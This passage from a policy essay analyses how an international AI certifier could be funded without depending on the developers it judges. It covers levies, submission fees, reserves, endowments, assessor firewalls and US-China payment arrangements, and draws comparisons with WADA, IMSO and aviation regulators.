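| Submission fees | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| Levy | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $130 million |
| Levy plus public core funding | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $144 million |

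A levy prevents losses from refusals and halts, but not from a default. Public money cuts the loss in a default from $70 million to $56 million because developers owe less. If the levy is legally binding, the unpaid money also remains a debt that the certifier may collect later. Under a per-submission schedule, by contrast, a developer that stops submitting models owes nothing. If it did so during a six-month halt, the certifier would have only $65 million for the year.

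The Academy for Educational Development's *Comparative Study of Regulatory Fiscal Autonomy Around the World* (2013) recommends funding regulators from a mix of government budgets and fees. However, the OECD's *Financial resources* describes a 2021 survey of 57 regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport, in which 41% of those with mixed funding said they had lacked enough money during the previous five years. The share was considerably lower among those with a single source. Each funder may have expected the other to fill the gap, though the OECD does not claim that mixing caused the shortages.

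Having each funder pay for a different job would make that harder. Governments could pay for writing standards, which Nguyen and colleagues want to keep free of industry money. If governments cut their share, everyone would see that work stop. The Health Effects Institute, a US air pollution research body, takes money from the federal government and the motor industry. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), separate committees review its projects independently of the sponsors.

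### Fees and budgets fixed in advance

A non-refundable submission fee removes the certifier's financial reward for approving a model. It still rewards the certifier for doing more reviews unless it matches the cost of one more review. In the example, each review adds about $1 million in computing costs, while most other costs are fixed. If the fee were also $1 million, the certifier's net income would stay the same whether ten developers had to resubmit or ten expected models were never submitted. A levy and public money would cover the remaining costs.

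A flat fee would not suit reviews of very different sizes. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of leading developers, estimates costs from about $300,000 for a limited check to several million dollars a year for continuous access, but describes these figures as very uncertain. Kalkar and colleagues would charge in bands that reflect the expected work, including how much a model has changed. A developer would then have a reason to describe a major change as a minor one, so the certifier should choose the band itself.

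A fixed annual levy protects the certifier's income from refusals and pauses. But if the levy is based on last year's training compute, a developer can lower its next bill by moving a run to an affiliate or delaying it until January. To limit this, the certifier could count compute across whole corporate groups and average it over three years, although averaging would undercharge a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

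Someone still has to set the certifier's total budget. The OECD calls budget decisions like this a "pinch-point", a time when outsiders have more chance to influence a regulator, and 90% of the regulators in its survey face one every year. A binding five-year budget would stop a developer or government from punishing a refusal to certify by cutting the next year's budget. All five years would have to be binding, though. Peru's economic regulators have three-year budget programmes, but the finance ministry fixes only the first year and can change the other two. More than a quarter of the surveyed regulators could have their approved budget changed without oversight by the legislature.

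A guaranteed budget also protects a certifier that does poor work. Governments should therefore be able to replace its managers for incompetence or misconduct without changing its income.

Companies that pay the fees regain influence as the renewal approaches. Negotiators on the FDA's next fee agreement finished their technical talks about 16 months before the current fees expire, so even a five-year term leaves little more than three years without bargaining. A developer can't refuse this year's fee, but it can lobby for a lower rate, shorter reviews or narrower tests in the next agreement, and the certifier's managers will know that when they judge a model in the fourth year.

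An automatic extension would weaken this pressure. If governments failed to agree on a new rate, the old one would continue and the certifier would stay funded. Developers would then have to persuade governments to change the rate, instead of blocking a deal and waiting for the old one to expire.

Automatic indexation spares the certifier from asking for more money every year, but it works badly if the index doesn't match the certifier's costs. If testing costs rose by 30% a year while fees rose by 3%, in line with consumer prices, the budget would buy only half as much testing after three years. An index tied to developers' capital spending, the basis of Koivula and Tlaie's levy, could overshoot just as badly. An index of specialist pay and computing prices would be closer, but it would miss any increase in the amount of testing each model needs, which governments would have to deal with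 at renewal. Developers that wanted a weaker certifier could also push for a low index at the start, when the difference would look trivial.

### How large a reserve

A reserve lets the certifier refuse a model from a large payer and survive the dispute that may follow. A simple formula gives its size:

reserve = share withheld × years of dispute × annual budget

If a developer that owes 35% withholds it for two years, the certifier needs 0.35 × 2 × $200 million = $140 million.

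Many regulators could not keep that much. The OECD survey found that 11% of regulators could carry money into the next year without restrictions and 49% could under conditions. Latvia's utilities regulator reduces companies' fees once its savings exceed 25% of fee revenue. Under that rule, the certifier in the example could hold $50 million, which would replace the missing payments for about eight and a half months.

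The carbon-credit board described earlier was much better protected. Accounts from UNFCCC (2022) show that it had held $45 million in reserve since 2009 and spent $14.5 million in 2021, so the reserve could have covered about three years of spending at that rate. A $40 million transfer to the Paris Agreement's carbon market in 2021 came out of its other savings. This is only one case, but it suggests that a reserve with a stated purpose may be safer than a general surplus.

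The amount developers might withhold is hard to predict because a dispute over the levy formula could involve every company that expected to gain from a change. If companies that owed 60% of the budget stopped paying for two years, the certifier would need $240 million to replace their payments. The law should therefore make developers pay their bills while they appeal. The reserve would then have to cover only unpaid bills from companies that broke the law or ran out of money.

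Advance payment would also help, and Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require it. If developers paid a year ahead, the certifier would already have the first year's money when a developer stopped paying. The reserve needed for a two-year dispute would then fall by half, to $70 million.

A new certifier that built its reserve by adding 10% to a $200 million levy would take seven years to save $140 million, and it would have to make its first refusals long before then. Its founders should therefore fill the reserve before the certifier opens. They should also let the certifier draw on the reserve automatically when a payment is late, because a government that could block a withdrawal could cause the shortage the reserve is meant to prevent. Governments might still use a large reserve as an excuse to cut the regular budget, so the treaty should exclude the reserve from budget negotiations.

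Capping each company's share of the certifier's funding reduces the reserve it needs. With a 25% cap, the certifier would need $100 million to cover a two-year dispute with one payer. In other industries, audit firms often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* expresses doubt that those limits would work for auditors with so few possible clients. A certifier with a 10% cap would need at least ten payers. The cap should apply to whole corporate groups and count gifts and free computing, because a developer could otherwise stay below it on paper while giving far more.

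### Whether an endowment could replace fees

The certifier would not need yearly payments from developers if it had a large enough endowment. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an irrevocable endowment for a new institute that would study AI companies, markets and rules. It notes that the US AI Safety Institute lost its original role in less than two years, and argues that an irrevocable gift would separate the research from its funder.

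Certification would cost far more than research. An endowment that paid out 4% a year, an illustrative rate, would need $5 billion to produce $200 million annually. The largest developers could afford that, since $5 billion is about 6% of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. It would be harder to persuade them to give so much money to a body that might refuse to certify their models.

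*An IAEA for AI* (cknoll, 2026), an open letter from June 2026, suggests how one of them might start. In it, cknoll asks Anthropic to give about $1 billion to an international agency that would check how much computing power developers use. An outside party would hold the money in escrow until enough other contributors had joined, so that Anthropic would not pay alone. The proposal is one person's idea, drafted with an AI model, and nobody has adopted it. At a 4% payout, $1 billion would provide $40 million a year, the same as the public contribution in the mixed schedule.

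The letter also proposes recognizing only contributors as legitimate frontier developers. This would bring in more donors and reduce dependence on Anthropic. But the letter offers donors "a hand in writing the rules", which would restore much of the influence that an irrevocable gift is meant to remove.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people can post, has an endowment too small to fund it from returns alone. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust. Meta promised $130 million in 2019, and the board later announced another $150 million. A 4% return on that $280 million would have been about $11 million a year. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. The trust spends its capital on the board, so it needs new money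 from Meta every few years.

An irrevocable trust protects only the money it already has. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million, which secured the Oversight Board's work until 2028, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. This is less than half of one year's funding at the earlier rate, so the board probably has savings or plans to spend less. Announcing the gift, its co-chair praised "Meta's leadership" (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Charities often thank donors this way, but a certifier that did so would find it hard to defend its next approval of the donor's model.

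The endowment's investments could also tie the certifier's income to its verdicts. If Anthropic donated its own shares and the certifier kept them, a refusal that lowered the share price would shrink the endowment. Ordinary stock funds would pose a weaker form of this problem, since they hold large amounts of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock. The certifier should sell donated shares at once and avoid investments that include AI companies.

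### Pools, assigned assessors and firewalls

A pooled fund and central assignment matter most if the certifier uses outside assessors. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that under this and similar plans, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

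A pool alone would still let developers choose lenient assessors. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that promote outside evaluation of AI, therefore propose that a separately governed fund administrator choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would submit test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that met its technical requirements. It would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

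The developer could challenge an assignment only if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. This rule is fair, but a developer could exploit it by hiring a strict assessor for unrelated consulting and then objecting that the assessor had a conflict. If only four firms were qualified, doing this twice would remove half of them. The certifier should therefore bar its assessors from consulting for any developer that pays the levy.

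Assessors would still want more work from the pool. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that pay that doesn't depend on the result is not enough if an auditor thinks future contracts or access depend on favorable findings. The administrator could base future assignments on the quality of past work, but it would need other experts to review that work.

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that called a dangerous model safe would risk its own money, so it would have a reason to be accurate. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, so one with $10 billion would lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $10 billion one. Insurance might improve judgements about ordinary accidents, but it would help less with judging the catastrophic risks that an international certifier would mainly exist to prevent.

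Kalkar and colleagues would keep all findings from the fund administrator, so that it could not delay a payment over a finding it disliked. This firewall works fairly well when one organisation pays assessors and another judges their work.

Inside a single certifier, the same managers would be responsible for both the budget and the assessments. If a refusal led the 35% payer to default, the certifier would lose $70 million, the cost of 175 of the 300 staff in the earlier example. A director worried about that loss could favor approval without ordering it, by asking for one more round of tests before every refusal, giving the strictest team less computing, or appointing someone more lenient to lead the next review. The testers would also know which companies paid most of their salaries, even if they never spoke to the billing department. A firewall can stop instructions and private information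 from reaching the testers, but managers and testers would still have reason to fear the shortfall.

The certifier would therefore need an enforceable levy and a reserve as well as a firewall. It could also protect its decision-makers. Kalkar and colleagues note that at Meta's Oversight Board, a separate group of trustees must agree before a member's contract ends. Members of an AI certification panel could have similar protection and serve single, fixed terms, so they would never have to seek anyone's approval for another term.

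### Staff moves and outside audits

Even if a certifier's funding is secure, its testers could be lenient towards developers they hope to work for. A cooling-off period, which temporarily bars former staff from working for a developer they recently assessed, weakens that incentive but would also make recruitment harder. If 30 of the 300 staff left each year and the certifier paid each up to $400,000 to stay away from developers for a year, the rule would cost up to $12 million a year, or 6% of the budget.

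People also move from developers to the certifier, and many of the best candidates own shares in their former employers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes prohibiting lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period excluded too many experts, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit. A ban on jobs with developers is easy to avoid if it does not cover consulting or jobs at cloud companies that own large stakes in developers.

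An outside audit of the certifier's accounts could reveal unpaid bills, private discounts and undeclared gifts. Kalkar and colleagues want an independent audit of the assessment fund every year, with public results. Outside bodies can already examine the spending of every regulator in the OECD survey, so this would be an ordinary requirement.

Auditing the certifier's decisions would be harder because there would be few of them. Suppose it normally refused a quarter of submissions, but refused at most one of the 14 from its largest payer. That would happen by chance about 10% of the time, so an auditor could conclude little from a single year. A more useful check would be for outside experts to reread the evidence in a random sample of cases without knowing which company had built the model. But they would need access to confidential material and might still guess the developer from the model's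 design.

### Who should set the rate and hear appeals

Of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 43% set their own fees and another 45% proposed them to a legislature or government. The OECD says no regulator should set fees to recover its costs without arm's-length oversight. A certifier with full control over its fees could raise them to pay for unnecessary work, while governments with full control could cut them after the certifier refused to approve a model they wanted approved. The OECD also warns of problems where ministers set fees in an industry in which the government owns companies. A government that relied on a developer's models for its military could have a similar conflict of interest.

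The certifier could estimate its costs, and a separate fee board could then approve the total and apply the formula. The treaty should bar developers' employees from the board and prevent any one country from appointing most of its members. The board should not see the findings of pending reviews. Governments would set the formula and the limits on the total in advance and change them only at renewal.

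Developers also need somewhere to challenge their bills. They should pay first, as Meta and TikTok did in the EU case, and receive interest if they win. Any refund should come from the reserve, which the other payers would refill the following year. Otherwise, a developer could use an appeal to reduce the certifier's budget during a review. A different panel should hear appeals against refusals to certify, so that a developer couldn't offer to drop a fee dispute in return for a better verdict.

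A developer that cannot pay is different from one that refuses. Curl describes how the physics laboratory CERN temporarily suspended Greece's membership fees in 2011, during the country's debt crisis, so that it could stay a member. Albania's water regulator meets companies that have missed their fees and agrees on payment contracts before it goes to court. An AI certifier could do the same for a struggling start-up. But it could also use a private payment plan to reward a cooperative developer or pressure a difficult one, so the fee board should approve each plan and publish it.

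### A sample design

These rules could work together in a certifier with, for illustration, a $200 million budget, 40 expected submissions and about $1 million of computing per review.

| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Public core | Governments pay $40 million a year for standards, appeals and outside audits. |
| Levy | Frontier developers owe $120 million a year in total, payable in advance. Each company's share depends on its group's average training compute over three years, with a cap of 35%. |
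| Submission fee | Developers pay about $1 million per review, based on its computing cost, with no refund after a refusal. |
| Budget period | The levy is fixed for five years and rises with specialist pay and computing prices. It continues if governments cannot agree on a new one. |
| Reserve | The founders provide $84 million before the certifier opens. It can draw on this automatically when a developer misses a payment. |
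| Assessments | A separate administrator assigns and pays outside assessors without seeing their findings. A panel whose members serve single terms makes the decisions. |
| Fee disputes | A fee board approves the bills, and developers pay while they appeal to a separate tribunal. |
| Conflicts of interest | Former staff observe a cooling-off period, and outside experts check both the accounts and a sample of decisions. |

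The same formula, with the levy in place of the whole budget, gives a reserve of 0.35 × 2 × $120 million = $84 million. Ten refusals would not reduce the certifier's income. A six-month halt in submissions would cost it $20 million in fees but save the same amount in computing. If the largest payer stopped paying its levy and made none of its 14 submissions, annual income would fall by $56 million and computing costs by $14 million. The reserve could cover that $42 million gap for two years, even if every other developer also paused submissions for part of that time.

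The cap would need at least three payers, and it would be much safer with more. If two developers merged and their combined share exceeded 35%, the others would have to cover the difference. The certifier would still depend on developers for access to their models.

This design's biggest weakness is that governments would have to enforce almost all of it. They would create the debt in national law, collect it through their courts, appoint the fee board and agree on each new budget. A government that wanted to protect its leading developer could stop enforcing the levy and wait for the reserve to run out. The certifier would then have to cut more than a fifth of its budget or charge the remaining companies more. A critic could reasonably say that a government willing to enforce all these rules would also be willing to fund the certifier itself, and that an unwilling one could undermine either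 arrangement.

A levy still has some advantage over a government grant, which a legislature must approve every year. The levy stays in force until someone changes the law, and taxpayers do not pay for it. The design should therefore protect the certifier quite well against a developer acting alone, but it offers much less protection against one whose government takes its side.

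## Would US and Chinese developers pay the same body?

The developers that matter most to an international certifier are American and Chinese, and their governments distrust each other. The companies could easily afford to fund one certifier together, but both governments would have to permit the payments, agree on a fee formula, and let an outside body judge models they see as strategic assets.

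### What joint payment would require

US and Chinese developers could pay the same body only if both governments allowed it. A compulsory levy would need a law in each country, and either government could order its developers not to pay a voluntary fee. If the certifier were based on a formal treaty, the United States could join only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

The payments would also have to be legal, which depends partly on which US restrictions apply to the Chinese developer. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included the AI developer Zhipu since January 2025, restricts the technology that a company can receive but does not stop it from paying a fee. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent, mainly affects defence contracts. If the Treasury imposed its much stricter blocking sanctions on a Chinese developer, the certifier's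 American staff would need a licence to deal with that company, and US banks would have to freeze any dollar payment from it that they handled.

A standing exemption from US sanctions could solve this. The US Treasury already exempts the official business of UN agencies under many of its sanctions programmes, though it can withdraw such exemptions. China has its own rules, including a 2021 law that lets it retaliate against organisations that help carry out foreign sanctions on Chinese companies. A certifier that refused a Chinese developer's fee to comply with US sanctions might therefore face Chinese retaliation.

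The testing and advice that a developer's fee buys could cause more legal difficulty than the fee itself. US export rules can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when the conversation takes place in California. The certifier might need a licence if its testers told a Chinese developer how to repair a model's safeguards, or if a Chinese tester read an American developer's training records. In June the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, so it would probably object to Chinese inspectors examining future ones.

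The two sides would then need a common fee base. A fee of roughly 0.02% of total revenue from four American companies would have funded the $200 million certifier. At that rate, Alibaba would owe about $27 million a year, mostly on its online shopping revenue, and Anthropic about $14 million. Charging the fee only on AI revenue would favor Chinese developers, which often charge less for their models or give them away.

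A charge on training compute would give Chinese developers a strong reason to under-report it, because a full declaration could show the US government which suppliers to shut down. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power will come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The US government is trying to close off both sources.

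The two governments could agree on a total for each country and let each government divide its total among its own companies. They would not need a common formula, and most company data would stay in its home country. But diplomats would have to renegotiate the totals as one country's industry grew faster than the other's.

Protecting model secrets would also cost money. Each country could keep its models at a secure site on its own territory, where a mixed team would run agreed tests and take away only agreed results. The certifier would need at least two such sites. Each host government would control who entered its site, and could undermine a review by delaying visas even if every developer had paid its fees.

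A country's votes should also not depend on how much its developers pay. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mainly on its financial quota. The United States has about 16.5% of them, enough to block major decisions, which need 85%. Under a similar rule, China would see an AI certifier that got three-quarters of its money from American developers as an American body. One vote per country would be easier for China to accept, but the US government might object that American companies were paying for decisions it couldn't control. A safer rule would give neither country a majority on the certification panel or a veto over its verdicts.

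### OpenAI's proposal and the Shanghai organisation

OpenAI has supported a body that would include both countries. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from May, describes a group of governments led by the United States, with China as a member. The group would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. Benchmarks are a step towards certification, but the article mentions no power to approve or refuse a model and no plan for paying staff.

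Sam Altman returned to the idea in the Financial Times on 2 July, proposing what Chesterman and Hall describe as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They criticise him for leaving out the UN. American leadership might make the forum acceptable to Washington, but it gives Beijing reason to doubt that Chinese companies would get fair verdicts.

China created its own organisation two weeks later, on 16 July, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* notes that the agreement revived an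 earlier Chinese proposal. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). At least 37 countries have signed, but the United States has not.

WAICO is not a certifier. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a telecommunications body of mainly post-Soviet states. The ministry says the agreement upholds "joint contribution and shared benefits" but does not explain who will contribute how much. China may well pay for most of WAICO at first, as the host and by far the largest AI power among the members.

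António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave WAICO some standing beyond China's partners, but American developers seem unlikely to pay it fees. Their lawyers would also worry about sanctions, because WAICO might spend an American company's fee on services for Iran.

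### What the US-China talks have covered

The two governments have also begun to talk directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. The leaders then agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

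*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out what Beijing might want from the November US-China dialogue on AI. The two countries would agree on how to grade risks, starting with what counts as a major one, and on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. China also wanted to participate fully in a wider discussion that included other countries. A certifier would need shared definitions like these before it could issue a certificate that both sides understood the same way.

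Bessent's list was partly similar. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to two Straits Times articles, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the second, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve such talks, but Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

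Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two governments are a long way from a treaty that sets fees and sends inspectors into their companies if they cannot yet put a short principle in writing.

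The next round of the separate AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. Neither government had announced a joint certifier by early December, and none appeared in the published agendas.

Trump's public statements suggest he would oppose a shared certifier. In Shenzhen, he told leaders of Asia-Pacific countries that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. He may therefore accept cooperation that he and Xi control. An international body that charged American companies and could delay their models would be much closer to the regulation he rejects. His administration has already fought a shipping charge that it called a global tax.

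Xi sounds friendlier to international rules than Trump. He has called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump has warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In Shanghai in July, Xi opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI or putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He was largely complaining about American chip controls. Xi has not offered to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese models, and China might resist that as firmly as the United States would.

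Trade disputes could easily spread to the certifier's fees. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA reports that the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A country that wanted to retaliate without raising tariffs could suspend its companies' payments to a shared certifier, with little harm to its own economy.

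### Rival satellite operators with one overseer

American and Chinese organisations already submit to the same overseer for maritime distress services. The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), a small intergovernmental body in London, checks that satellite operators keep running the services ships use to call for help and receive safety warnings.

IMSO began as part of Inmarsat, which governments set up in 1979 to run satellites for shipping. They privatised the satellite business in 1999 but kept IMSO to make sure the new company did not neglect distress calls. Under its convention, the operators pay for the secretariat, meetings of the member states, and checks that each operator meets its obligations. The assembly of member states, in which each country has one vote and the operators have none, decides how to divide these costs among the operators.

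For two decades Inmarsat was the only operator in the system. The UN's maritime agency, the International Maritime Organization, recognised the American company Iridium in 2018 and China's BeiDou messaging service in November 2022. Viasat, another American company, bought Inmarsat in 2023.

IMSO's cost rule is the same for operators of any nationality. Once BeiDou's operator has signed a public services agreement with IMSO, it owes a share, as Inmarsat and Iridium do. The obligation comes from that agreement, so recognition alone does not show that the operator has paid anything. IMSO also audits the data centres that governments use to track ships over long distances, and recovers the cost from the centres. The United States and China both run such centres, so they probably already pay the same auditor in this small way.

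IMSO's method of charging would suit an AI certifier quite well. Satellite operators cover the costs, governments set the formula, and paying gives the operators no votes. But IMSO's work is far less sensitive than an AI certifier's would be. An inspector can check whether a distress service meets the international standard of 99.9% availability without learning how to build a better satellite. A poor result for BeiDou would embarrass China without changing the balance of power. Operators also benefit from recognition, because international rules require ships to carry approved distress equipment. An AI developer would benefit in the same way only if countries refused to admit uncertified models.

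### The swimmers and the missing dues

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) shows what can happen when one power thinks a shared body has been too lenient with another. Governments and the Olympic movement each pay half of its core funding. The United States owed about $3.6 million for 2024, more than any other government and roughly 6% of WADA's budget.

Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, in early 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen and did not punish them. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) decided it could not disprove this explanation and did not appeal. The public learned of the case only in April 2024, when The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported it. By then, several of the swimmers had won medals at the Tokyo Olympics.

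WADA appointed a retired Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to investigate. He found no sign that it had favored China and considered its decision not to appeal reasonable. American critics were not satisfied, partly because WADA had chosen him. They also pointed to a New York Times report that China had given WADA nearly $2 million beyond its required dues, some of it for the investigations department. There is no proof that the gifts affected the case, but they made WADA's decision harder to defend.

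In January 2025 the White House drug policy office confirmed that it had withheld the US dues for 2024 from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). Under WADA's rules, the United States then lost its right to a seat on the agency's board and executive committee. WADA could lose more than the American share, because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay.

WADA kept operating. Most of its income came from elsewhere, and American athletes still had to follow its rules to compete. When the International Olympic Committee awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it had also added a contract clause that would let it withdraw the Games if the United States did not respect WADA's authority.

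An AI certifier would have much less protection than WADA. If American developers provided three-quarters of its budget, a similar dispute would cost it more than ten times the share of income that WADA lost. It would also have no equivalent of the Olympics to withhold. Access to foreign markets might serve the same purpose, but only if many countries required certificates and kept requiring them despite the US government's objections.

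The case suggests that an unpopular approval can threaten the budget as much as a refusal. If the certifier approved a Chinese model that American officials believed was unsafe, they could stop paying even though no American company had received a bad verdict. Such a dispute seems likely, because Bessent already calls some Chinese models "dangerous" and says people use them in cyberattacks. China could react the same way if the certifier approved an American model with strong hacking skills.

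### Four ways to organise payment

US and Chinese developers could pay one certifier directly, pay it through their governments, or fund separate certifiers that recognise each other's results. Alternatively, only one country's developers could take part. To compare these options, suppose a single certifier costs $200 million a year and makes 40 reviews, each using $1 million of computing. In an invented split, US developers pay $150 million and make 30 of the submissions, and Chinese developers pay $50 million and make ten.

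| Arrangement | If the American side stops paying | If the Chinese side stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees to one body | The certifier loses $150 million a year but can refuse certificates to the companies that owe it money. | It loses $50 million and can do the same. |
| National collectors for one body | It loses $150 million through a single decision in Washington, even if the companies have paid. | It loses $50 million through a single decision in Beijing. |
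| Two certifiers with mutual recognition | The American certifier runs short, while the Chinese one keeps its full budget. | The Chinese certifier runs short, while the American one keeps its full budget. |
| A certifier for a US-led bloc | It loses nearly all its fees. | Nothing changes, because Chinese developers never paid. |

**Direct fees** would work best if a single company refused to pay. The certifier could suspend that developer's certificate and collect the debt through a national court, while everyone else continued to pay. They would work much less well if a government forbade all its developers to pay. If American developers stopped both paying and submitting models, the certifier would save $30 million in computing and face a gap of $120 million a year. The sample design's reserve of $84 million would last about eight months. The same reserve would cover a Chinese withdrawal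 for about two years.

If the certifier survived on Chinese fees alone, its American staff might also have to leave, and American developers would stop giving it models. To keep the two sides equally important, the founders could limit each country's developers to half of the fees. But Chinese developers, who would get only a quarter of the reviews, would then have to pay $100 million instead of $50 million, and they would probably refuse.

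Under national collection, each government would charge its own developers and pass an agreed total to the certifier. This would be easier to accept than direct fees, because the certifier would not need to handle payments from companies under sanctions and Chinese developers would not have to show their accounts to a foreign body. However, each government could easily stop all of its developers' payments at once.

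If one government kept the fees its companies had paid, the certifier could refuse to certify those companies' models. That would be unfair to the companies, but it might make them lobby their government to hand over the money. The certifier could instead keep reviewing their models without payment, but both governments would then see that they could stop paying without losing anything. The treaty should settle this in advance. Under a reasonable rule, the certifier would honor existing certificates and finish reviews in progress, but accept no new submissions from that country after, say, six months without payment.

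With **two certifiers**, each country would certify its own developers and accept the other's results. No fees would pass between the countries, so sanctions and exchange rates would matter very little, and neither country could cut off the other certifier's funding.

In aviation, agreements between the US Federal Aviation Administration and its Chinese counterpart let each regulator rely on much of the other's work when it approves an aircraft. Each pays for its own staff and can still disagree with the other. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX two days before the United States did. It cleared the aircraft in December 2021, more than a year after the United States. Neither decision deprived the other regulator of income, and trade later recovered. In November 2026, a China Southern Airlines subsidiary agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737-8s, a MAX model, according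 to The Straits Times.

Mutual recognition would cost more in total than a single certifier. In the earlier example, $160 million of the $200 million goes to staff, facilities and everything else except computing for reviews. If each certifier had to spend that $160 million, the two together would cost $360 million for the same 40 reviews. The Chinese certifier could probably be smaller, but it would still need a full range of experts and secret tests.

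American developers might also see little value in Chinese recognition. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a certificate valid there would bring them few sales. Certificates would matter more in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, where American and Chinese developers both want customers. Those governments could require a certificate from either certifier, which would give both groups of developers a reason to pay.

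Trust is the bigger obstacle. Each certifier would feel pressure to approve its own country's models quickly, especially if the other seemed to be doing so. Bond ratings became more generous when Fitch grew into a serious rival, and national pride could make the effect stronger among AI certifiers. The two certifiers could limit this by sharing some test methods and repeating a sample of each other's reviews. This would be fairly easy for models with public weights, but repeating reviews of closed models would again risk exposing secrets to the other country's certifier.

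Separate US and Chinese certifiers are the only form of joint certification that fits what Washington and Beijing are already discussing. The two governments have agreed to talk about testing methods and shared definitions of risk, but neither has agreed to pay a common body. The certifiers could begin by testing a few public models in parallel and comparing results, and recognise each other's certificates only after their results have agreed for several years.

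A certifier backed by only one bloc could start sooner than one that includes both the US and China. A US-led certifier could grow out of Hassabis's standards body or Google's reciprocity plan. Its fees would come almost entirely from American developers, so it would not need Chinese money but would close without American support. Chesterman and Hall name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the possible leaders of a coalition without the US or China, but those countries have too few frontier developers to pay for much testing.

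Without Chinese developers, the certifier would have a serious gap in coverage. They release some of their best models with public weights, so people inside the bloc could use these models whether or not the certifier had approved them. Testers could examine such models without the developer's permission, as the US government's CAISI did with several DeepSeek models in 2025, using taxpayers' money. A bloc certifier would also need public money for this, or would have to charge its own members for testing a competitor's products. It would have no access to closed Chinese models before release, or to models that Chinese companies used only internally.

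WAICO could become the other bloc's equivalent, funded mainly by Chinese developers, if its members gave it testing powers. Countries such as Indonesia, which joined WAICO but also buys American technology, would then have to decide whose certificates to accept. If they accepted both without an agreement between the blocs, a developer refused by one certifier could apply to the other, and the certifiers would compete for the same fees.
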